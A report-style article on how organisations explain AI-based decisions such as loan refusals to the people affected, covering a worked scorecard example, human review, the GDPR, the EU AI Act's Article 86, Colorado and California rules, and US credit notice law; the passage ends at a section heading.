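# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect, and when and how humans should review them

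## How an AI decision reaches a person

Banks, welfare offices, health insurers, employers and online platforms use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, medical cover, a job or an account. Some of these systems are short formulas that add up points. Others are neural networks with millions of internal variables, or language models that read a case file and draft a decision. The person affected often sees only the result. The organisation that made the decision may owe them an explanation, and may have to arrange for a human to review the case.

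An *affected person* is someone about whom an organisation makes an AI-based decision, or whom an AI system's output shows or describes. The *provider* is the organisation that develops and supplies the system. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions, and it answers to the affected person. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The EU's AI Act divides the roles in the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that, under the Act, people must seek their explanation from the deployer.

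### One loan application, step by step

Consider an invented lender that buys a scorecard from a software firm. The scorecard turns four facts about an applicant into one number:

Score = 620 + 20 × monthly net income in thousands of euros + 5 × years in current job − 0.8 × percentage of card limit used − 25 × missed payments in two years

The lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. One applicant's sum looks like this:

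| Item | Her value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 620 |
| Monthly net income (thousands of euros) | 2.4 | +48 |
| Years in current job | 2 | +10 |
| Percentage of card limit used | 80 | −64 |
| Missed payments in two years | 1 | −25 |
| **Score** | | **589** |

The applicant falls 11 points short, so the lender refuses her the loan. But she never missed a payment. The missed payment on her file is an error that the lender doesn't know about, and with a correct file she would have scored 614 and got the loan.

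The error was in the data. The lender took her income and job history from the application form, and the other two figures from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records and sells them to lenders. The provider had no part in gathering these figures. It had already chosen the four factors and their weights by fitting them to the repayment histories of past borrowers, and its formula was applied correctly to a wrong number. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that a mistaken decision can originate outside the model's internal logic, so someone who inspects only the model will miss some mistakes.

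*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual chain, in which a model turns data into a score and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. Here the lender set the threshold, which is a judgement about how many defaults it will accept in return for how much business. If it had chosen 585, the applicant would have got her loan despite the false entry.

The refusal is an *adverse decision*, one that denies, reduces or withdraws something the affected person sought or had. If nobody at the lender considered the case, it is also a *solely automated decision*, one in which no human took a meaningful part. The lender could instead have arranged *prior review*, in which a human finishes checking the case before the decision takes effect.

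The lender then sends her a notice. It may give the *principal reasons*, which are the few factors that counted most against her, or a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to go the other way. Either kind of explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it names what actually produced the output. A letter citing her age would be unfaithful, even if it sounded plausible, because the formula doesn't include age.

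The applicant decides whether to object, and she knows that she paid on time, which nobody at the lender or the software firm knows. She can tell what to dispute if the lender writes that it counted one missed payment, but not if it writes only that she did not meet its criteria. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) divides an idealised challenge into six steps: the person learns of the harmful output, asks for an explanation, considers whether to object, argues her case, hears the other side, and gets a resolution. Citing research on dozens of real disputes, he adds that organisations also deny responsibility, withhold information and delay.

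A reviewer then considers her objection. This is *appeal review*, because the refusal has already taken effect. The *review file* is everything the lender shows the reviewer about the case. If the file contains only the score and the bureau's entry, even a careful reviewer will redo the sum, get 589 again and uphold the refusal. The reviewer can find the error if the file also includes her bank statements, but may still miss it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence.

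People who judge a review process use two rates that are easy to confuse. The *override rate* is the share of all reviewed decisions that reviewers change, rightly or wrongly. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong decisions that they correct. Suppose reviewers look at 100 loan refusals, 20 of them wrong. They reverse 10, including 8 of the wrong ones. The override rate is 10% and the detection rate is 40%. Twelve wrongly refused people still have no loan, which a manager could not tell from the override rate alone.

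### Who suffers harm, and when the stakes are high

AI can also harm people who, unlike the rejected loan applicant, never applied for anything. A chatbot might falsely tell its users that a named man has a criminal conviction, or an image generator might produce a degrading picture of a real woman. These cases involve no cut-off, and the person usually gets no notice like the lender's letter, so they may learn of the output late or never. The remedy also differs, because the person will mostly want the output corrected or removed.

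Some adverse decisions call for much more care than others. A setting is high-stakes to the extent that the harm is severe, nobody can fully undo it later, and the person depends on the service. All three factors came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about people whose welfare New York had cut off or was about to cut off. New York repaid the withheld money to anyone who won a later hearing, but the majority thought this insufficient, because an eligible recipient could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". Having to find food and rent each day would also make it harder to fight the decision. The justices contrasted welfare recipients with a blacklisted government contractor or a taxpayer who loses an exemption.

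It is harder to judge how seriously a refused loan affects someone. An applicant who can try several other banks may lose little, but if they all buy her file from the same credit bureau, each will see any false entry in it. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that the European Commission did not think a mailed brochure affected anyone significantly, even if a computer had picked the recipients. Bygrave thought that charging one website visitor more than others might have a significant effect. He also argued that a decision can matter even if it changes nothing, as when an employer tests job applicants and then hires none of them.

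### Three purposes of an explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, begin with how the affected person might use an explanation. She might use it to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds to contest it, or to learn what to change to get a different result in future. They argue that none of these uses requires explaining how the system works internally.

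In the loan case, the three purposes call for different information. To understand the refusal, the applicant needs the four factors, their effect and the cut-off. If she wants to change the outcome, it might help her to know that cutting her card use to 66% of the limit would lift her score just above 600. This is *recourse*, which means changing one's own situation so that a later decision is favourable. The advice is correct, but following it would cost her money and leave the false entry uncorrected. She needs *contestation*, which means arguing that the lender's decision was wrong when it was made and that the lender should reverse it.

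Huang and Grote explain why people seeking recourse and people contesting a decision need different advice. Someone seeking recourse assumes the decision was sound and cooperates with the organisation. Someone contesting a decision suspects an error, and the organisation may not want her to find it, because a proven error can damage trust in it or make it liable. In their view, the information she gets need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review even if not to overturn the decision. They also separate both purposes from justifying the model as a whole, which is a matter for experts and concerns everyone the model scores. Showing that a scorecard is accurate on average does not rule out an error about a particular applicant.

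A person can challenge the norm used to justify a decision as well as the facts behind it. In an example from Diakopoulos, a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, and defends its threshold by citing its responsible-lending policy. She can reply that her debt-to-income figure is wrong, or accept the figure and argue that a norm of fair lending should override the policy.

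### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes an influential argument that organisations owe people explanations in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She begins with a general test for when a right may restrict what decision makers do. The restriction is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, if no alternative protects that interest equally well, and if everyone can reasonably accept the burden.

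Vredenburgh calls this interest *informed self-advocacy*, roughly the ability to speak up for oneself knowing how things work. It includes having a say in the rules, holding decision makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness, and planning one's conduct to meet the rules. It matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, where a few people have authority over the rest and knowledge of the rules is scattered across offices. She argues that such an institution is not legitimate or fair if people can neither correct mistakes nor find out how to comply. She thinks the problem can also arise without algorithms. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom a human bureaucracy arrests and executes without ever telling him the charge.

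Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to test the objection that people need evidence of wrongdoing and that explanations are an expensive extra. Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a string of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test, and his father filed a discrimination complaint on that evidence alone. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most people who learn that some factor counted against them cannot tell whether the employer was justified in using it unless they also know the rule and the reasons behind it.

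To keep costs down, she asks decision makers to provide a high-level description of the rules, with reasons, and free experts to help people use it, much as caseworkers do in welfare systems. She does not generally require them to trace how the system reached one person's result. She cites an Australian welfare algorithm that divided each claimant's yearly income evenly across fortnights, and so issued false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, claimants could correct mistakes without an explanation specific to their own case.

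That worked because the fault lay in the rule. The loan applicant's problem is a false entry, though the rule itself is defensible. Even the clearest description of the scorecard would not reveal the error, so she has to know what the lender has on file. Vredenburgh leaves room for this by accepting that lenders owe more personalised explanations in societies where people depend heavily on credit, but this need seems more central than her treatment suggests.

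Others reject a general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT Research (2025), with which both are affiliated. Huang and Grote report that critics also see a double standard in asking more transparency of algorithms than of human institutions, and say that laypeople don't know enough statistics to interpret the explanations they get. These last two objections don't have much force against a four-factor scorecard, but they are more serious for a neural network, where people would have to rely mostly on the free experts. Vredenburgh herself warns that people cannot use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, and that such a process is of little use to them if they cannot tell whether to appeal.

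### Origins before 2016

US courts worked out much of this for human officials. Under the procedure at issue in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, New York City sent welfare recipients a letter with reasons and gave them seven days to request a paper-based review by a higher official. The U.S. Supreme Court found no fault with the content of the notice, but required that recipients be able to appear in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer before payments stopped. An impartial official who had taken no part in the decision under review had to decide the case and state the reasons and evidence. Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would keep paying money it did not owe and could not recover. The majority conceded some extra expense but thought that prompt hearings would limit it.

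The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), the final text of France's data law of January 1978, barred courts from basing any assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for an assessment. The law also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and the reasoning in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them. The loan applicant would most need the right to know and contest the information. If someone disputed a record, the organisation holding it bore the burden of proof, unless the information had come from that person or with their consent.

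Bygrave traces Article 15 of the EU's data protection directive to these French provisions. A bill before the Assemblée nationale to transpose the directive also described its substance as strongly influenced by the French model. Article 15 required member states to grant people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluates such things as creditworthiness or performance at work (European Union, 1995). It allowed exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts and for decisions under a specific law. Article 12 added rights to "knowledge of the logic involved" and to the correction of inaccurate data.

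Bygrave recounts the reasons the European Commission gave while drafting the directive. It feared that people would lose influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone, and that officials would give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result, an early description of automation bias. The remedy only partly addressed these fears. On Bygrave's reading, an organisation facing a successful objection had to re-examine its criteria critically but could then keep them.

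The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the rule as its Article 22. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who reads the regulation as "a version of algorithmic due process", with the same opportunity to be heard that the welfare recipients won in 1970.

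## Finding out which explanation the law requires

A deployer that refuses someone may owe an explanation under several laws at once. These laws put the duty on different organisations, and some apply only when no human took part in the decision. A deployer can work out what it owes before the system goes into use, one type of decision at a time:

1. Find out where the affected people live and what the decision concerns. The GDPR covers most organisations that handle data about people in the EU. Colorado and California protect their own residents, and only for decisions in listed fields such as lending, housing and work.
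2. Write down who takes the decision, who calculates the score and who supplies the data. Each may owe the affected person something different.
3. Establish what a human does before the decision takes effect. If a human really decides, California's rules fall away and so, usually, does the GDPR's duty to explain the logic. Colorado's act and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can still apply.
4. For each law that remains, record who must receive the explanation, what triggers it, what it must contain and when it is due.
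5. Draft one notice for use before the decision and one for use after it. Each should meet the fullest content requirement and the earliest deadline.
6. List whatever the organisation wants to keep secret, with the legal ground for each item.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR

The GDPR puts its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. In the loan example, the lender is the controller, and the credit bureau is a separate controller for its own records. The software firm is normally not a controller, since it never handles the applicant's data.

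Article 13 covers data the person provides herself, such as the income on the application form, and the controller must inform her when it collects the data. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as the bureau's record of missed payments. In this case, the controller must inform her within a month and also tell her the source. Article 15 lets her ask for a copy of her data and much of the same information. Article 12 gives the controller a month to answer her request, and two more if requests are complex or numerous.

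All three articles contain the same clause on automated decisions, which applies at least to the significant, solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers. The controller must tell the person that it makes such decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe their significance and envisaged consequences for her. The regulation doesn't define "meaningful".

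### The dispute of 2017

Legal scholars disagreed about whether this clause entitles a person to an explanation of the decision about her. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it does not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining how it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 usually require the information before the decision is made, when nobody can explain it yet, so those articles can only concern the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so in their view a request under Article 15 also yields only a general explanation.

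The GDPR mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation but is not binding. The European Parliament had proposed putting an explanation in the binding articles, but the final version left it out. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that people had only a right to be informed, and warned that organisations could avoid even this by adding a nominal human to the process.

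Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it is useful to the person who gets it, above all for exercising her other rights. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated from explaining the decision. With the loan scorecard, anyone who knows the formula and the applicant's four values can work out her score of 589, so a full account of the system already explains why she was refused.

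In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale asked whether a right to an explanation would help people much even if it existed. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use an explanation, and a law that relies on them to police algorithms may give them only an illusion of control. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties that apply even if no one complains, such as impact assessments and certification, and in other GDPR rights such as erasure.

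### A refused phone contract at €10 a month

The dispute over the wording reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known in the case as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), according to which she could not afford it.

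CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy freed it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not allow her to understand how D&B had arrived at the score, and its decision became final. D&B still supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough, so CK sued again, in Vienna's Administrative Court.

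That court now had to work out exactly what D&B should hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert asked for four things:

- CK's personal data that D&B had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The court had reason to want this check, because the information D&B had given CK showed her to have very good credit, while the actual assessment had judged her unable to pay €10 a month. If so, D&B's explanation lacked detail and also didn't reflect how it had assessed her.

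The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required, and the judges answered on 27 February 2025. They compared the word "meaningful" across the EU's languages. Some versions suggest useful or relevant information and others important or intelligible information, and the judges decided that the clause carries all of these senses. They also considered its purpose, which is to let people use their rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it. People cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. The judges therefore concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person affected. The controller has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied".

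The judges held that a controller cannot comply by simply sending a complex formula or algorithm, or by describing every computing step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It also cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complicated. The ruling doesn't forbid formulas. A lender with a four-factor scorecard could well print the calculation, since most applicants could follow it.

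The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to letting people understand which of their data the controller used and how it used them. The corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data were used. A controller should follow the press release, because a list of data alone would hardly describe a procedure.

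The Court treated checking the data as a separate matter. People can check their data by using their right to a copy of it, which extends to a credit profile that the controller generated itself. The refused loan applicant should therefore ask the lender for both an explanation of the refusal and a copy of her data, which would show her the false entry.

In the 2017 dispute, the judges took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. They judged the information by what the person can do with it, and they relied on the recital that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had discounted. But they tied the right to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the warning about nominal human involvement still applies. CK's experience supports Edwards and Veale. More than five years after she won a final judgment, the courts were still working out what D&B had to tell her, and the Court of Justice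 sent that question back to Vienna.

### When the organisation claims a trade secret

Austrian law excluded, as a rule, any access to personal data that would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the contested information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The authority's staff are under a duty of secrecy.

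A controller can prepare for this by checking whether each item in the explanation is a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known in the trade, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a scorecard may meet these conditions, but the entry in the applicant's file and the fact that the lender counted one missed payment against her will not. The controller should send her everything that is not in dispute, because secrecy can never justify withholding all information.

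The ruling leaves open whether the controller must go to the authority on its own initiative each time it withholds information, or only once the person complains. Until a court settles this, it is safer for the controller to tell the person that information has been withheld, on what ground, and where she can complain. Otherwise she may not know that there is anything for the authority to weigh.

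### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The GDPR right offers little help to someone rejected by a person who had looked at a machine's score. Article 86 of the AI Act was meant to cover such cases too. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces the wording as of 27 July 2026.

The right belongs to anyone subject to "a decision which is taken by the deployer", so the organisation that refused the person must explain the decision, even if another company produced the score. CK would have turned to the phone operator under this article, whereas she pursued the scoring company under the GDPR. That fits with the Court's earlier ruling in the SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

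Article 86 applies only when the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The word "solely" doesn't appear, so a job applicant can invoke the article even if a recruiter read the system's ranking and then made the decision. (The Service Desk's summary refers to decisions "made by" high-risk systems, which is narrower than the article and has no legal force.) Article 86 covers fewer fields than the GDPR, which applies to automated decisions in any field. Annex III is a closed list that includes uses in employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which is also on the list.

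Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but the lender might argue that its scorecard is not an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which requires a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The scorecard only adds up points when in use, but its provider derived the weights from past borrowers' records. A lender that wants to avoid the argument can treat the scorecard as covered.

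The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant ones, as under the GDPR. The people affected must also consider it bad for their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's words "they consider" seem to make the person's own view decisive, so a deployer could not refuse a request merely because it disagrees. The loan applicant could cite data protection, a fundamental right in the EU that a false entry plainly concerns.

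The deployer then owes "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". On a natural reading, the main elements include whatever a human contributed. It is less clear how much the deployer must explain about how the model produced its output. Suppose an employer tells an applicant, "A tool ranked you 40th of 60, and we interviewed the top 20." This describes the tool's role and, in a sense, the decision, but the applicant still doesn't know why she came 40th. Since the ranking determined who got an interview, the factors behind it are surely among the main elements. An employer that cannot get them from its provider will have trouble complying.

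Article 86 sets no deadline or required form for the explanation. EU or national law may make exceptions, and the article applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already grant the same right. The GDPR therefore takes precedence for solely automated decisions, and Article 86 mostly helps people whose case a human decided using an AI system's recommendation.

### Whether Article 86 can be used now

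The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its general provisions followed on 2 August 2026, according to a timeline by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the deadline. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

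Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amended Article 113 postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. White & Case note that the deferral is limited to that chapter. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so based on the dates alone, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

But Article 86 gives rights only against deployers of a "high-risk AI system", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in section 1 of Chapter III. A deployer can argue that no system legally has that status until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. An affected person can answer that the article refers to the list in Annex III, which anyone can read, and that legislators could have said so if they had wanted to postpone the right.

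The deployer's argument looks somewhat stronger. The classification rules exempt some listed systems from high-risk status because they pose little risk, and nobody can apply those exemptions before the rules themselves apply. Article 111 of the original Act also weakens the affected person's argument, because it spared operators of high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk duties began, unless someone later changed the design significantly. An affected person can cite Article 86 today but should not count on it before 2 December 2027, and should base her request on the GDPR where she can. A deployer loses little by answering now, since it will need the same process within a year.

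The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in the same package as the Omnibus. According to White & Case's account of the Omnibus, Parliament and Council were still negotiating them.

### Colorado's act and its rules

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 requires an explanation whether or not the affected person asks for one (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. The new law covers technology that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar output, if that output "materially influences" a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential public services.

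The deployer must give notice that it uses such a system. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that a prominent public notice can be enough at this stage. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. This second notice must also explain how to get more information, including the types and sources of the personal data. An adverse outcome includes materially worse terms, so someone who gets a loan at a much higher price may also be owed this notice.

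The person can then ask for the data, have factual errors corrected (but not scores or predictions), and request a human review. The reviewer must be a trained person with authority to override the decision. But the deployer has to offer review only where that is "commercially reasonable", according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. A deployer that makes many small decisions will be tempted to use that condition to avoid offering review. Correcting the facts is enough for the loan applicant, provided that the lender also reconsiders her case with the corrected file.

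The act left many details to the state's attorney general, whose office published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. Deployers should work from that final text, but the drafts show which points were in dispute.

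The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required a notice to state specific principal reasons, such as "credit score and length of employment", rather than refer to "internal standards or policies". If a score was among the reasons, the deployer had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one example, a tenant had to pay a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, based on rental history and credit score.

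Even that tenant could not tell what to dispute, because "rental history" is a kind of data, not a fact about her. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of a comment that Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft, gives a better model. Instead of writing that it considered "employment information", an employer could write that its records show four months of relevant experience and that it requires twelve. An applicant given that explanation can check the record, question how the employer applied the requirement, or argue that the conclusion doesn't follow.

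Business groups thought the October draft asked too much. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to naming each source of data, including data brokers and courts, and proposed naming categories instead, such as "consumer reporting agencies". A category would leave the loan applicant to guess which bureau holds the false entry. Although a deployer with many suppliers may find it hard to trace every source, it should at least name the company that supplied the data to it directly. Crenshaw accepted this as a fallback.

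He also argued that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer a model. This is possible with a simple formula like the loan scorecard, which contains five secret numbers (the starting score and four weights). Five applicants with sufficiently different figures could solve for all five by pooling their data and scores. One applicant alone could not, and pooling would reveal far less about a large neural network. Withholding every applicant's score seems a large sacrifice to protect the simplest models.

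Under the August draft, a provider's secrecy could also leave gaps in the notice that the affected person received. The provider could withhold trade secrets from the deployer if it cited its legal authority and still supplied enough information for the act's purposes. The deployer had to pass on only those details of the system and its data that the provider had supplied. A deployer can prevent such gaps by requiring the information it needs in the purchase contract.

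Another dispute was over when an AI output counts as having influenced a human's decision. Under the adopted rules, as Staney quotes them, a score or recommendation is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The deployer can rebut this presumption, but needs evidence of what else the decision maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. Crenshaw had complained that an earlier version would apply even to a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. This is true, but an outsider cannot tell that reviewer from one who followed the score, and only the deployer can keep the evidence.

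Crenshaw also wanted the state to exempt fixed rules and cut-offs, arguing that they involve no discretion. A broad exemption could leave the loan applicant with no protection, even though a formula and a cut-off decided her entire case. Under the October draft, consistently applying hard cut-offs was one way to rebut the presumption, but a lender should read the final wording closely before relying on that.

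Colorado's proposed response times follow California's pattern. The American Financial Services Association's *AFSA Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) welcomed the August draft for giving businesses ten days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to resolve it. It also welcomed standards for when the notice that lenders must already give under federal law would satisfy Colorado's act. The October draft added a 15-day limit for telling people which other companies hold their data, which Crenshaw wanted to extend to 45 days.

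Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and affected people cannot sue under it. Until 2030, if a violation can be fixed, he must give the organisation 60 days to fix it before taking action. His office said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw criticised as too vague to plan around. A loan applicant who gets a poor notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot force the lender to improve it.

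### California's rules

California's rules, issued under the state's consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan describes their scope as narrower than Colorado's in most respects. A business must pass one of three thresholds: about $28 million in yearly revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The rules cover only decisions that provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or health care, and they exclude insurance and public benefits.

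The rules also require that the system replace or substantially replace human decision-making. They don't apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's act can still apply in that case, so an employer with applicants in both states may have to notify one group but not the other about the same hiring process.

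Where the rules do apply, people learn more in advance than they do in Colorado. By the time it collects their data, the business must tell them which categories of information affect the output, how it uses the output, and what role any human plays. It must either let them opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions such as certain hiring and admissions tools. Afterwards, they can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the output about them, and how the business used that output.

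California's privacy law may give loan applicants less than the list of covered fields suggests, because it excludes personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions. That will include much of a lender's file on an applicant, who would then have to rely on the federal credit notice.

### What the refused loan applicant can expect

The table assumes that she lives in the EU and that nobody at the lender considered her case before the refusal. The last rows show what would apply if she lived in Colorado or California instead.

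| Law | Recipient, and who must provide it | Trigger | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 13 | The applicant, from the lender | She fills in the application form | That a scorecard decides alone, how it works in outline, and what may follow for her | When the lender collects the data |
| GDPR, Article 14 | The applicant, from the lender | The lender gets her record from the credit bureau | The same, and the bureau's name as the source | One month at most |
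| GDPR, Article 15 | The applicant, from the lender | Her request | A copy of her data, including the missed payment and the score of 589, and how the four factors led to the refusal | One month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The applicant, from the credit bureau | Her request | The bureau's record on her, and any available information on where the entry came from | The same |
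| GDPR, trade secrets | The data protection authority or a court, from the lender | The lender claims that the weights are secret | The weights, so that the authority or court can decide what she may see | The ruling sets none |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant, from the lender | Her request after the refusal; doubtful before 2 December 2027 | The scorecard's role and the main elements of the decision, so far as the GDPR doesn't already give her this | None stated |
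| Colorado, notice | The applicant, from the lender | The refusal | What the lender decided, the scorecard's part in it, her rights and how to use them; under the August draft also the principal reasons and her score | 30 days after the decision |
| Colorado, requests | The applicant, from the lender | Her request after the refusal | Her data, correction of the missed payment, and human review where commercially reasonable | 45 days under the drafts |
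| California, advance notice | The applicant, from the lender, if it passes a threshold and federal law doesn't exclude her data | The lender plans to use her data in the scorecard | What data affect the score, how the lender uses it, and how to opt out or appeal | At or before collection |
| California, access | The applicant, from the lender, on the same conditions | Her request | How the scorecard processed her data, her score, and how the lender used it | 45 days |

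## Working out the main reasons behind a score

Since the 1970s, US credit law has required lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and it has unusually detailed rules on how to choose them. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which regulators implement through Regulation B. A creditor must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

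The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, a creditor must give reasons that describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. If a scoring system marked someone down for the age of her car, the creditor must tell her so, even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

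A creditor may name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision, so "length of residence" is acceptable as a stated reason. The refused loan applicant could spot the error from "missed payments" but not from "card use".

If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a human then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the human considered. If her score neither passes nor fails her and a human then refuses her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and what the human considered.

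The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a separate notice when a creditor relies on a credit bureau's report. In a letter to a congressional committee, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) says the notice must identify the bureau and offer a free copy of the file, which the consumer can request within 60 days. The notice need not give the reasons for the refusal. A Federal Reserve guide says the creditor must also disclose any credit score it used, and the CFPB's commentary mentions up to four key factors behind that score, or five if one is the number of inquiries. Listing these factors doesn't satisfy ECOA, because they explain the score, and the creditor may have refused for other reasons. But if the loan applicant requested the free file, she would see her false entry.

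### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. Circular 2022-03 stated that a creditor could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its technology was too opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 stressed the need for specific reasons when a model uses data that applicants wouldn't expect to matter.

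The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice by the CFPB (2025) covered many guidance documents dating back to 2011, and the National Consumer Law Center points out that the withdrawal was not based on the merits of the guidance.

Lenders with complex models can no longer look to the circulars for guidance, but they must still give accurate reasons, because that duty rests on the statute, the regulation and the commentary. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern discrimination through unequal effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) confirms that the amendment left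 the notice requirements in place.

### How the comparison group changes the reasons

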